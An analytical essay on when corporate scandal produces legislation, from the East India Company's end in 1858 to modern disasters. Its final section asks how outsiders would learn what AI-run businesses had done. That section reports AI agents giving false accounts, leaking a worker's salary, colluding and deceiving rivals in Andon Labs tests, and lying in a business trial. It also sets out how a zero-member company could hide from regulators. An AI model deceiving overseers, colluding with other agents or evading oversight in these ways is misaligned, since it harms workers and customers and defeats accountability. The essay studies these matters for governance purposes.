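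Baring summarised the Company's petition for the Commons on 9 February, three days before Palmerston's speech. The Company argued that it had won India at its own expense and governed it for a century at no cost to the British treasury. It said ministers had had the final say since Pitt's time, so if the system had failed, it made little sense to abolish the junior partner and give full control to the senior one. The Company asked for a full inquiry into the causes of the mutiny. Removing it without one, it said, would lead the world to believe that it had nearly lost India and that the government had dismissed it to satisfy public indignation.

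Mill also feared for Indians. The Company claimed that its first duty was to them, and it thought they might take its abolition as the end of religious toleration, which could cause a general rising. The Company also warned against a minister who did not have to consult his council, because the council would have no influence but would make his decisions look as if experts had approved them. It argued that a useful council would draft the despatches itself, and that most of its members would not owe their seats to the minister.

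The petition is a strong argument against hasty reform but a weaker one for keeping the Company. If ministers already had the deciding voice, Palmerston could reply that they might as well have the responsibility too. Mill's claim that the Company's rule had been the most beneficent ever known was hard to reconcile with the Madras report, then less than three years old. He reasonably feared that the timing of the change would provoke a general rising, but none followed.

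In the closing prayer of its petition, which Hansard prints in full, the Company noted that "the thoughts of every public man in the country are fixed on India". It offered this as a reason for a thorough inquiry, but Palmerston saw it as a reason to act before their attention moved on.

### A new government and the same policy

The Commons debated Palmerston's motion for three nights and voted 318 to 173 on 18 February to let him bring in his bill to end Company rule. He lost office the next day over another bill, to punish plots like that of an Italian exile who had tried to kill the French emperor with bombs made in England. Members thought this second bill gave in to French pressure.

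The Conservatives took power under Lord Derby, with Disraeli as chancellor of the exchequer. Many of them, including Disraeli, had just voted against Palmerston's motion because they thought it unwise to legislate during a rebellion. On 26 March Disraeli told the House that the vote had settled one point, "the termination of the authority of the East India Company", and Hansard records no attempt by him to reopen it. The change of party altered the details of the plan but did not save the Company. The new ministers first proposed a council partly elected by voters in cities such as Manchester and Glasgow. Members ridiculed the idea, and the government dropped it.

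In July 1858 the Company asked the Lords to let its lawyers argue against the final bill. Lord Shaftesbury disagreed with the petition but presented it anyway, because he thought so important a body should be able to put its last appeal on record (Hansard). The Government of India Act became law on 2 August. A secretary of state, with a council of fifteen, took over the powers of the directors and the Board. The outgoing directors chose seven of the council's members. The Company remained in existence to pay its guaranteed dividend and closed in 1874.

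### Outrage, money or an empty shell?

The parliamentary debates support little of Dalrymple's account of 1858, in which the rebellion alerted Victorian ministers to the dangers of greed and self-interest and the British state finally tamed a greedy corporation. By then the Company had not traded for 25 years, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend. Palmerston praised its administration, and he complained that it was slow and unaccountable, not that it was greedy.

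But Palmerston had reason to be polite, since blaming the Company would have meant blaming the ministers who supervised it, as Argyll had pointed out in 1856. He came closer to an accusation near the end of his speech, when he asked whether Britain was "wholly irresponsible" for the atrocities, having had a century in which to educate Indians. Outrage therefore probably mattered more than his formal case suggests, because it gave him a public that expected change and made delay look weak. The Madras report had already given Parliament proof of widespread torture under Company rule, and Parliament had left the Company in place. Fear for British lives and the empire seems to have moved members much more than Indian suffering did.

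Money explains less about the end of Company rule than about Parliament's interventions in 1773 and 1784. The government brought in a bill for an East India loan, which Hansard lists among the business of 5 February 1858, a week before Palmerston's speech. But the plan to remove the Company was already public in January. Palmerston did not base his case on the cost of the war, most of which Indian taxpayers would have to pay whether the Company or the Crown ruled.

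The Company's earlier losses help explain why abolition was easy in 1858, although Fox's bill had met strong resistance in 1783. By 1858 the shareholders could keep their dividends, merchants had no reason to defend the Company, and examinations had removed most of the patronage. A mutiny in 1806 suggests that a rising without these changes might not have ended Company rule. Sepoys at Vellore, in southern India, killed more than a hundred British soldiers after the army changed its rules on dress and religious marks. The directors recalled the governor of Madras, but Parliament left the Company in charge. The mutiny was over in a day, though, so its small scale may be enough to explain Parliament's response.

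A proposal was also ready. Palmerston recalled that leading members had said in 1853 that a complete change must come before long, and the Madras petitioners had asked for Crown rule in 1855. The Board already existed, so ministers only had to give its president the directors' powers and some expert advisers. In Kingdon's terms, the rebellion opened a policy window for this proposal.

Without the rebellion, Parliament would probably still have ended the Company's government within a decade or two, since the 1853 Act had left the Company with no fixed term and few supporters. But Parliament would have been very unlikely to do so in 1858, five years after renewing the Company's powers. The rebellion therefore explains why Company rule ended when it did, and the reforms since 1813 explain why there was so little resistance.

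### What stayed the same for Indians

Palmerston had promised that little would change in India beyond the signature on the next despatch. British officials stayed in their posts, collecting the same land tax and running the same courts. Former Company men sat on the new council. India's revenues now paid the Company's dividend and debts as well as most of the cost of suppressing the rebellion.

Some policies did change. In November 1858 the Queen issued a proclamation much like the one Disraeli had suggested, promising to honour treaties with the princes and not to impose Christianity. The government stopped annexing states whose rulers died without natural heirs. It also increased the proportion of British soldiers in the army and kept most of the artillery in their hands, which made another rising harder. The proclamation promised qualified Indians a fair chance of public office, but the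 examination for the senior civil service was held in London, and no Indian passed it until 1863.

Crown rule did not prevent famine either. When the rains failed in southern India in 1876, the government kept relief wages low and continued to allow grain exports, and several million people died.

Parliament did not watch India much more closely than before. A sequel to the January letter, dated 31 August 1858, again written as the Company and also on The Victorian Web, asked whether Parliament would ever leave the new secretary of state alone. It mostly did. The old charters had forced Parliament to hold an inquiry every twenty years, but after 1853 it had no such deadline. The secretary's salary came from Indian taxes, so the Commons did not have to vote on it each year. Ministers presented Indian accounts annually, but members became notorious for missing the debate.

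## How often does scandal lead to law, and under what conditions?

Parliament passed a major law after about half of the Company's public scandals. Three of the six main statutes between 1773 and 1858 followed an outcry within three years, while the Charter Acts of 1813, 1833 and 1853 came when the Company's privileges were due to expire. The Hastings trial, the charges against Wellesley and the Madras torture report also drew attention, but Parliament did not take powers from the Company after any of them. Research on other companies and disasters also suggests that scandal makes a new rule more likely, though by less than the famous examples imply.

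### How long each episode took

The table gives dates and lags for the four main episodes, with the Madras torture report for comparison. The nabob dates are rough because people resented fortunes made in India for years before anyone investigated them. The Hastings row covers only his offer of money to the Company in June 1780, because Burke's committee could date it precisely.

| Episode | Harm | First public report in Britain | Inquiry | Law | Lags | What else pressed on Parliament |
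|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal famine | Mass deaths by May 1770 | 23 March 1771 | Select Committee on the Company in general, spring 1772 | Regulating Act, summer 1773 | 10 months to the report, then about 27 to the law | The Company's request for a loan |
| Nabobs | Clive's presents after Plassey, 1757 | No clear date; complaints by 1761 | The 1772 Select Committee | Regulating Act, summer 1773 | About 4 years to the complaints, then 12 to the law | The Company's request for a loan |
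| Hastings | Money of unknown origin, June 1780 | Eleventh Report, November 1783 | Select Committee, from 1781 | Pitt's India Act, August 1784 | 41 months to the report, then 9 to the law | War with Mysore and a request for financial relief |
| Rebellion | Mutiny at Meerut, May 1857 | End of June 1857 | None before the Act | Government of India Act, August 1858 | 7 weeks to the report, then 13 months to the law | The war itself; the Company had no fixed term |
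| Madras torture | Courts knew of it by 1806 | July 1854 | Commission, September 1854 to April 1855 | None on the Company's powers | 48 years to the report | Nothing urgent; Parliament had renewed the Company's powers in 1853 |

Distance explains only part of the delay. The public waited 41 months to read about Hastings's money, several times the length of the voyage from Calcutta. The directors in London knew about it for at least the last 22 of those months, and officials in Madras had known about torture for decades. The rebellion became known in seven weeks because nobody could have hidden it.

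Neither quick discovery nor a quick inquiry guaranteed a law. The Madras government appointed its commissioners about two months after the first speech in the Commons, the fastest response in the table, but the Company kept its powers. In 1858 Parliament abolished the Company's government without an inquiry. The 1781 committee was already sitting when it came across Hastings's money, so in that case the inquiry led to the scandal.

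In each episode that ended in a law, Britain itself stood to lose. In 1773 and 1784 the Company was short of cash and the state's income was at risk, and in 1858 members of Parliament feared for British lives and for the empire. The Madras report on torture led to no law, although the evidence was strong and petitioners had already asked for Crown rule. The torture did Britain no harm, and ministers would have had to share the blame for it.

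A charter deadline was not enough when the threat was missing. In 1793 the charter came up for renewal while the Lords were still trying Hastings, and Parliament let the Company keep most of its monopoly. The Company's need for money was not always enough either. It was short of money both when Fox's bill failed in 1783 and when Pitt's passed less than nine months later, and a large part of the difference was who would control the Company's jobs.

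These cases all come from one company and one legislature, and two of them involve the same Act. With so few cases, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact. A larger sample would better test how often scandal comes before law.

### Two centuries of scandals and rules

The largest count is in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018), which covers 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the results were known, which left less room to search for a striking finding. A working paper of the same title (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) explains the counting.

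The team searched histories and leading newspapers for corporate scandals and asked local experts to check the lists. An event counted if people regarded the conduct as legally or morally wrong, if it caused outsiders material harm, such as a bankruptcy or a fall in the share price, and if there was a public outcry. Two researchers independently classified each case and dated it to the year the press first discussed it. The team also counted laws, standards and written codes on company accounts or investor protection, dating each to its enactment. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 rules. A famine like Bengal's would have been included, if at all, because of its effect on the Company's share price.

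They then tested whether scandals help to predict new rules. For each country and year, they recorded whether there was a scandal and whether there was a new rule. They asked whether the share of the previous three years with a scandal improved the forecast of a new rule, after allowing for recent rules, national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries. They also tested whether new rules help to predict scandals. Economists call these Granger causality tests, but they show only that one thing helps to forecast another, not that it causes it.

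The table shows how the estimated chances differ between a country that had none of these events in the last three years and a country that had at least one each year, with the other factors held at their averages.

| What happened in the last three years | Chance of a scandal this year | Chance of a new rule this year |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals: from no year to every year | 16% to 52% | 16% to 22% |
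| New rules: from no year to every year | 21% to 35% | 15% to 31% |

Scandals tend to precede regulation, but the effect is modest. Three years of scandal raise the chance of a new rule by six percentage points, while three years of rule-making raise it by sixteen. A country's recent rule-making therefore predicts new rules better than its recent scandals do.

The link between scandal and later rules also depends on the period. It is clear from 1946 to 2015 as a whole, but Hail and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance from 1800 to 1945, which includes the Company's last decades. They suggest that politicians faced less public pressure then, or that old newspapers reported fewer scandals. Their main British newspaper, the Financial Times, began only in 1888. The link disappears again after 1970, perhaps because scandals had become so common that few years without one were left for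 comparison. Japan had only eight such years and Britain six.

Scandals predicted later rules in 14 of the 26 countries, most strongly in Israel, Greece, South Korea and India. The effect was significant in emerging markets but not in developed ones. For accounting scandals and accounting rules alone, the effect disappeared after controlling for national income. That is a serious weakness, because rich countries have more companies, newspapers and regulators, and so tend to record more scandals and more rules.

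The second finding is that rules also predicted later scandals in 15 countries, and did not significantly reduce them in any country. Hail and his co-authors suggest that governments may not enforce the rules, that firms may move their misconduct to areas the rules do not cover, or that the rules may backfire. A more favourable explanation is that investigators learn from a rule what to look for. The United States banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977, and its securities regulator brought eight cases in the next ten years and more than fifty within twenty. The data cannot establish which explanation is right.

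The Company's history gives some support to the favourable explanation. In 1773 Clive could defend the presents he had accepted as customary. The Regulating Act then banned such presents, so when Hastings handled unexplained money in 1780, Burke could accuse him of breaking a law. A reform can therefore produce more scandals by making it easier to say what somebody did wrong. The number of scandals is a poor measure of whether a reform worked, so Hail may go too far in saying the results "cast doubt on the effectiveness" of regulation.

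The statistics also cannot show why a particular law passed. The team did not link each rule to the scandal that might have prompted it, and it dated rules by enactment, which may come years after drafting. If the same method were applied to 1773, it would record a scandal in 1771 or 1772 and a rule soon afterwards, which looks like outrage leading to law. It would miss the bills of exchange that Company men in Calcutta had drawn on the directors. Allowing for national financial crises, as the team did in some tests, might pick up the credit panic of 1772, but not one company's debt.

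### Disasters that led to treaties

Case studies can show more of how a law comes about, although they are worse at showing how often. The Option Space, a newsletter that covers the geopolitics of AI, looked at what followed several modern disasters in order to judge whether an alarming AI incident would lead countries to cooperate. It concluded that five conditions help:

- an institution that already has the expertise and the standing to bring governments together
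- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a technical or legal solution that is ready to use

Chernobyl is the clearest case of scandal leading to law. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, which forced Moscow to admit the accident. The Soviet government did not give a full account until 25 August. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged, produced two binding conventions within five months, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries after them. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same official severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan.

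After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American regulators changed their rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. The accident released very little radiation, but around 140,000 people left their homes, and a film about a similar accident and its cover-up had come out twelve days earlier. None of the harm crossed a border, and the accident led to no treaty. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators used the American inspection body as the model for a world association.

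Regulation to protect the ozone layer took longer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that common industrial gases were destroying the layer, and for about ten years the industry successfully lobbied against regulation. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then a United Nations agency had done preparatory work for an agreement, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, so it had less to lose from a ban.

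Covid-19 led to weaker law than its scale might suggest. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and took more than three years to do it. The 2025 agreement has no direct enforcement powers, and the United States has not joined. Governments also disagreed about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. The Option Space argues that this dispute and the rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder.

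The newsletter's cases were chosen because they were well documented and because people who work on AI governance often mention them, and it describes the result as a rough map rather than a predictive model. Four main cases are too few to show which of the five overlapping conditions mattered most. The study also concerns treaties, which are harder to obtain than national laws because several governments have to agree. Three Mile Island counts as a failure by that standard, but it changed how the United States regulated nuclear power, so it is closer to a success as an example of a legislature controlling its own country's companies.

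Some of the conditions fit the Company's history better than others. Harm had to reach the people who made the law, though it did not have to cross a border, which helps explain why Parliament responded differently to the rebellion and to torture in Madras. Institutions also mattered, since ministers already had a department for India in 1858 but not in 1773. The chemical industry's change of mind has a parallel in the Company's shareholders, who resisted less once Parliament had guaranteed their dividend. Clear attribution seems less important, since Palmerston proposed ending the Company's government without blaming it.

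Political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee give a more hopeful account of scandal in their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*. According to a review by Dave Karpf, they argue that corporate scandals can bring out opinions people already hold and push politicians to act, especially when the scandals do not fit existing party divisions. Culpepper said in a Kellogg Institute interview that scandals reveal a latent desire for economic regulation. The Blavatnik School of Government's announcement of the book gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015 and led to billions in fines, criminal prosecutions and new scrutiny of the rules.

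The point about parties fits 1783, when Fox's bill became a contest between his coalition and its enemies, and 1858, when the plan to end Company rule survived a change of government. But North passed the Regulating Act against an organised opposition, so agreement between parties helps but is not necessary. Famous scandals like Volkswagen's can show that a scandal can lead to a law this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because scandals that led nowhere are less likely to become famous.

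### Dalrymple and the question of nerve

William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, draws a bolder conclusion in a New York Times essay of 28 August 2026 that compares the Company with the large American technology firms. As reported in Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, he argues that the Company's fall shows that "states can master corporations", even those with private armies. He thinks governments still have the means to break up entrenched corporate power but lack "the political nerve to use them".

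He is right that the state won. The Company's army once had 200,000 men, twice as many as Britain's by his account, and the Crown took it over. But the takeover came 85 years after the Regulating Act, and Parliament had removed most of the Company's powers by then. The state also never had to fight the Company. Much of the Company's army had rebelled, and the Company needed British troops to recover northern India.

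Political courage does not explain the timing of regulation well. Fox showed plenty of it in 1783, when he tried to take all the directors' powers at once, and he was out of office within weeks. North acted when the Company could not pay its debts. In an earlier interview with The Daily Beast about his book *The Anarchy*, Dalrymple himself gave this more weight, calling the Company's insolvency in 1772 and the borrowing that followed "the most obviously relevant moment". That judgement fits the evidence better, because the loan gave ministers leverage over the Company that they had lacked five years before.

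The Madras report is the best evidence for his view, because Parliament could have removed the Company at any time and ministers chose not to propose it. But proposing it would have meant censuring their own record as supervisors, which is harder for ministers than standing up to a rich company.

Dalrymple also stresses how deeply the Company had penetrated Parliament, saying that around one in twenty members sat on its board and about 40 per cent held its shares. The first figure cannot describe any single moment, because one in twenty of the 558 members in 1768 would be 28, and the Company had only 24 directors until 1853. He may be counting everyone who served over a longer period. The shareholding is more important, but it gave the Company little protection once Parliament had guaranteed the dividend.

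Dalrymple points out that in June 2025 the US Army made senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. Common Dreams reports that political committees backed by donors from crypto, AI and a pro-Israel lobby have spent more than $180 million on the 2026 elections. Dalrymple reasonably treats the commissions as a sign of corporate power over the state, but companies can also depend on the state, as the East India Company did when it needed loans from Parliament. Technology firms that rely on government contracts may face similar pressure. But most modern companies have no charter that expires every twenty years, so legislators have no fixed date on which they must decide whether a company should keep its powers.

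## How would anyone learn what an AI-run entity had done?

Outsiders would probably learn what an AI-run entity had done from the banks, suppliers and software companies it dealt with, because it would have few or no employees to expose it. Those firms could hold better records than the East India Company's offices kept, but most have little reason to read them. The new AI reporting laws mainly bind the companies that build the largest models, so a business that only rents a model could do a lot of harm before anyone had a duty to report it.

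### Can a company have no people in it?

An entity is AI-run if an AI makes its decisions, even if a person owns it. A shop managed by an AI agent is AI-run if its human owner seldom intervenes, but a shop whose human manager asks a chatbot for advice is not. Ownership still matters for finding out what the entity did, because investigators can question a human owner.

American law may allow a company with no human owner at all. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, made this argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company whose owners ("members") set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restates the method in four steps:

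1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as a piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment, and any intellectual property that covers it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court, though the software doesn't become one. Bayern points out that the software need not be clever. It would need some way to hire a lawyer, since courts can rule against a company that fails to answer a lawsuit, but the founder could arrange for one in advance.

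The main legal objection comes from Matt Scherer, who thinks courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that the plan may fit the words of the statutes but defeats their purpose. To get around this, Bayern suggests that the founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Alternatively, human members could stay under an agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to change anything. Only one state would have to accept such a company, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the place that registered it.

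Bayern has the stronger practical argument, since companies with powerless owners are already common and a court would struggle to say where the line falls. Other scholars of AI and law, writing in Technical.ly, also say that some states allow an LLC with no members, for example after all the partners have died. But that happens by accident, and a judge might treat an LLC deliberately left without members differently. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on.

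Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems. These laws would probably not stop Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the software only decides what it does. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer, because it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers.

### How well could such a company hide?

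Bayern's early articles worried Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that software can lawfully control an LLC, and he calls legal entities with no human controllers "algorithmic entities". He expected them to do best in crime, because the police cannot arrest software and it has no fear of death. A company would let the software trade under a name without revealing that it was software.

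LoPucki thinks governments could not find AI-run entities, because they often do not know who controls the companies they register. He tested this with a Delaware corporation that had no directors. Delaware law requires the annual report to list at least one, but the online form for the 2016 report let him leave the name out. The state took his payment and in August 2017 still listed the corporation as in good standing.

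He also describes experiments by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, whose team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that set up companies for clients. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman opened an account for a Nevada company at one of America's five largest banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

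The obvious remedy is to make companies name the people who ultimately own or control them. LoPucki thought this had little chance in the United States, because states earn money by registering companies and many of the people registering them want secrecy. Congress did pass such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which left a result close to what LoPucki expected.

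LoPucki's argument is weaker on what AI adds. Human criminals already hide behind anonymous companies, and an AI-run company would use the same gaps in the registers. In a World Bank study he cites, investigators said that "front men", who lend their names to companies they do not control, usually confess once the police confront them. The difference is that a front man for an AI-run company could confess too, but might have no one to name.

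### What exists in 2026

No AI-run entity of any size is publicly known to operate without people behind it. In the trials that have made news, a human company supplied the money and could stop the agent. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exists, because an entity that somebody had set up to hide would not make the news. The trials' losses are better evidence that a large one is unlikely, since software that cannot run a gift shop at a profit would have trouble building a large business in secret.

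Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, has run most of the trials. It began with Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on the French site Developpez, every model failed when the test came out in late 2024, but by May 2025 Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human score. Anthropic, which makes Claude, then had a model run a small shop in its offices to find out whether AI could work for days or weeks without human help. By August 2025, seven real machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the machines for a fee.

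Anthropic's shop eventually made a profit after Andon Labs put a second AI in charge of the first and set it sales targets. Blockworks adds that customers may simply have grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts.

The best-known trial is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs rented the premises, put $100,000 in an account and told an AI agent called Luna to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. Rent of $7,500 a month would explain about half of that. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

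Andon Labs does more at the shop than the publicity suggests. An archived copy of Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its "Owner". A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says that if the shop fails, the fault will not lie with "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". But Andon Labs legally employs the three workers, reads the messages Luna sends them, and helped with permits.

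Humans played a large part in the August dismissal that made headlines as the first by an AI boss. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it while the worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna recommended "parting ways" only after Andon Labs told it to look up its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, as claiming only that there are no human "decision-makers", but even that overstates Luna's independence in this case.

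Other trials have done no better. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona, and iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report, says that the businesses on Andon Labs' platform still lose money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own online businesses. It lists fifteen companies, which had made twelve sales in total, and every one had lost between $18 and $503.

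Another company gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app, a computer and $350 for a 24-hour trial. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports five new users and no new revenue. It says in its headline that the agent lied, sent spam and lost $447, although the agent's balance fell by $99.50.

On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, which lets other people run companies with its agents. The agents get email, a telephone, a browser and a bank account. The user can step in at any level but need only set a general direction. Pion is still a preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs says automated monitoring is its highest priority. Outsiders could still hear less about mistakes made by agents on Pion. Andon Labs publishes its own agents' mistakes because it markets itself as a tester of agents, and a Pion customer whose agent did something embarrassing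 would not have that reason to publish it.

### The Company's leaks and their modern equivalents

Britain learned about the Company through channels that nobody had designed. They depended on people who wanted to confide, complain or show off, and, later, on Parliament's power to demand papers. The table pairs each channel with its nearest equivalent for an AI-run entity.

| How the Company's conduct came out | Nearest equivalent | Where it would fail |
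|---|---|---|
| Private letters from Company servants | Human staff and contractors | An online business may have no staff, and a contractor may see only one task |
| Rivals and aggrieved officers, such as Bolts and Francis | Competitors, suppliers and dismissed workers | An operator can replace one AI model with another without making an enemy |
| Nabobs with conspicuous fortunes | Bank records, or a human owner's spending | If there is no owner, nobody buys a country house |
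| The share price, and requests for loans | Unpaid landlords and suppliers | Most small companies have no share price, and a profitable one may need no loan |
| Papers that Parliament demanded | Logs, bank statements and the files of model and hosting providers | Someone has to know which firm to ask, before it deletes the files |
| Victims, whom Britain hardly heard | Customers and workers who post online or call a journalist | They may not notice the harm, or may not know that an AI caused it |

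Staff are the best source at present. Baristas at the Stockholm café put the odder purchases made by Mona, its AI manager, on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona had ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In San Francisco, an employee told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss". Andon Labs guarantees its shop workers' pay, so they probably risk little by laughing at the manager, unlike the British in Calcutta during the famine.

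A business that needs no physical premises or goods would lack this source. It would also lack the personal quarrels that did at least as much to expose the Company, because a replaced model bears no grudge and does not write a book. Francis wanted Hastings's job, and Bolts wanted revenge for his deportation.

One AI agent might report another. In an early run of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the FBI about a financial cybercrime it believed was in progress. This was a failure in a simulation, so it is hardly a model for whistleblowers, but it shows that software can raise an alarm without being told to. In a later version with several competing agents, Andon Labs found collusion and deception from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. Anthropic took the findings into account when it trained Opus 4.8, which deceived less. Whether agents expose or cover for each other may therefore depend on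 how developers train them, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Payments are easier to trace. The Company's debts became obvious in London when the bills from Calcutta arrived, and an AI-run entity also needs somebody to take its payments. According to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), many firms asked Mona, the AI running a café in Stockholm, for BankID, the Swedish digital proof of identity, which an AI cannot have. The check cost the café money, because Mona could not simply choose the cheapest suppliers. It also meant that either a human had to step in or Mona had to take the deal elsewhere. LoPucki's evidence suggests that a determined founder could find a less careful bank, but a business that wants ordinary customers has to deal with ordinary firms.

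American banks must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but the law forbids them to reveal that they have done so. Their reports can therefore prompt an investigation without causing a scandal. If legislators act mainly when the public is angry, these reports may lead to a prosecution but not to a new law.

### Better records and fewer reasons to read them

Software can leave far fuller records than the East India Company did. Burke's committee could not trace the £23,000 that Hastings had offered the Company. Bottleneck Labs could count the 1,129 actions its agent took through software tools in one day, including 908 typed commands. With a complete log and a bank statement, an investigator could probably have traced Hastings's money in an afternoon.

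That same day's work fed the model 320.7 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), which would take a person several years to read, so investigators would need other software to search it. They would also have to separate what an agent did from what it said about it. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that Luna gave false accounts of events at the shop. An AI wrote that summary, so it is not strong evidence of the details, which would need to be checked against a log of Luna's actions.

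The entity or its operator may control the log of the entity's actions and be able to delete it. The firms that supply the model and rent out the server may have copies, but how long they keep them depends on their policies. If the entity runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, investigators have no model provider to ask. A provider that has the facts may also withhold them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) suggests that OpenAI did so for many months after its agents took over a German-language wiki.

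Victims of an AI-run entity are in a much better position than Bengali cultivators were, because a cheated customer can complain publicly within minutes. Journalists also found Andon Market quickly. The OECD's entry is dated 10 April, nine days after the shop opened, and on 21 April the local news site SFist published *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). But the shop had sought press coverage, and a reporter could walk in.

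People often cannot tell that an AI has harmed them. Many of the applicants whom Luna interviewed by video call believed to the end that they were talking to a human, although Luna told one who asked why its camera was off that it was an AI. In April 2026 Anthropic let Claude buy and sell real goods for 69 of its employees, who made 186 deals worth about $4,000. It ran four versions of the market side by side and found a striking gap in performance, which the participants did not notice. Without that comparison, nobody would have known there was anything to complain about. A customer who does feel cheated may blame a badly run company, and if nobody attributes the harm to the AI, it won't lead to laws governing AI.

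### Who has a duty to report?

Reporting duties can make discovery less dependent on luck, because they do not rely on a resentful officer or a curious journalist. The recent AI laws place these duties mostly on developers.

| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline | Does it cover a business that only rents a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
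| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of those models | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, not yet in force | Providers, and also the businesses that use the systems | At most 15 days for providers; immediately for users | Yes, for high-risk uses |

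SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which are mostly events that kill or injure people, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If an AI-run company cheated its suppliers or underpaid women, its conduct would fall well short of that. If it did something worse, the duty to report would still fall on the model's developer, who might not know what a customer's agent had done.

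The EU's high-risk rules would reach an AI-run entity more directly. They treat software that recruits, manages or dismisses workers as high-risk, and Mona and Luna have done at least some of this. A business that uses such software must tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident, which includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unequal pay at a café in Stockholm might qualify, once the rules apply. The duty would also bind a company with no members, but its own software would have to make the report, and regulators would have nobody to punish if it did not.

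Older laws fill some of the gap because they apply to companies whoever runs them. European data protection law requires a business to report a leak of personal data within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Luna posted an employee's salary in a public channel of the shop's messaging system, and a business in Stockholm might have to report a similar leak to the regulator. An AI-run company must also file accounts and tax returns. These laws cover particular kinds of harm, though, and none requires a company to tell anyone that an AI is in charge.

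Whistleblower rules help least, because they depend on someone inside the company knowing what it did. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks at the largest AI developers, and the EU's general whistleblower protection extends to breaches of the AI Act. A shop assistant at an AI-run company could use the EU rule, but at a company with no staff there is nobody for it to protect.

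Employees, rivals and investors can still expose what an AI laboratory does. *The Invisible Charter*, a workshop paper that compares these companies with the East India Company, proposes mandatory "behavioral transparency" for AI laboratories. But an AI-run entity would usually be a laboratory's customer, and it could cause a scandal that the laboratory did not foresee.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes going further than current law. Developers would have to write down why a model is safe before releasing it, then report within 24 hours any event that weakens that argument. This would catch warning signs as well as disasters. The proposal covers only threats to national security and puts the duty to report on developers, but Ortega suggests in a footnote that customers and firms building on the models may also need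 a way to report. For AI-run entities, that suggestion may matter more than the main proposal, since a cheated supplier would probably know before the developer did.

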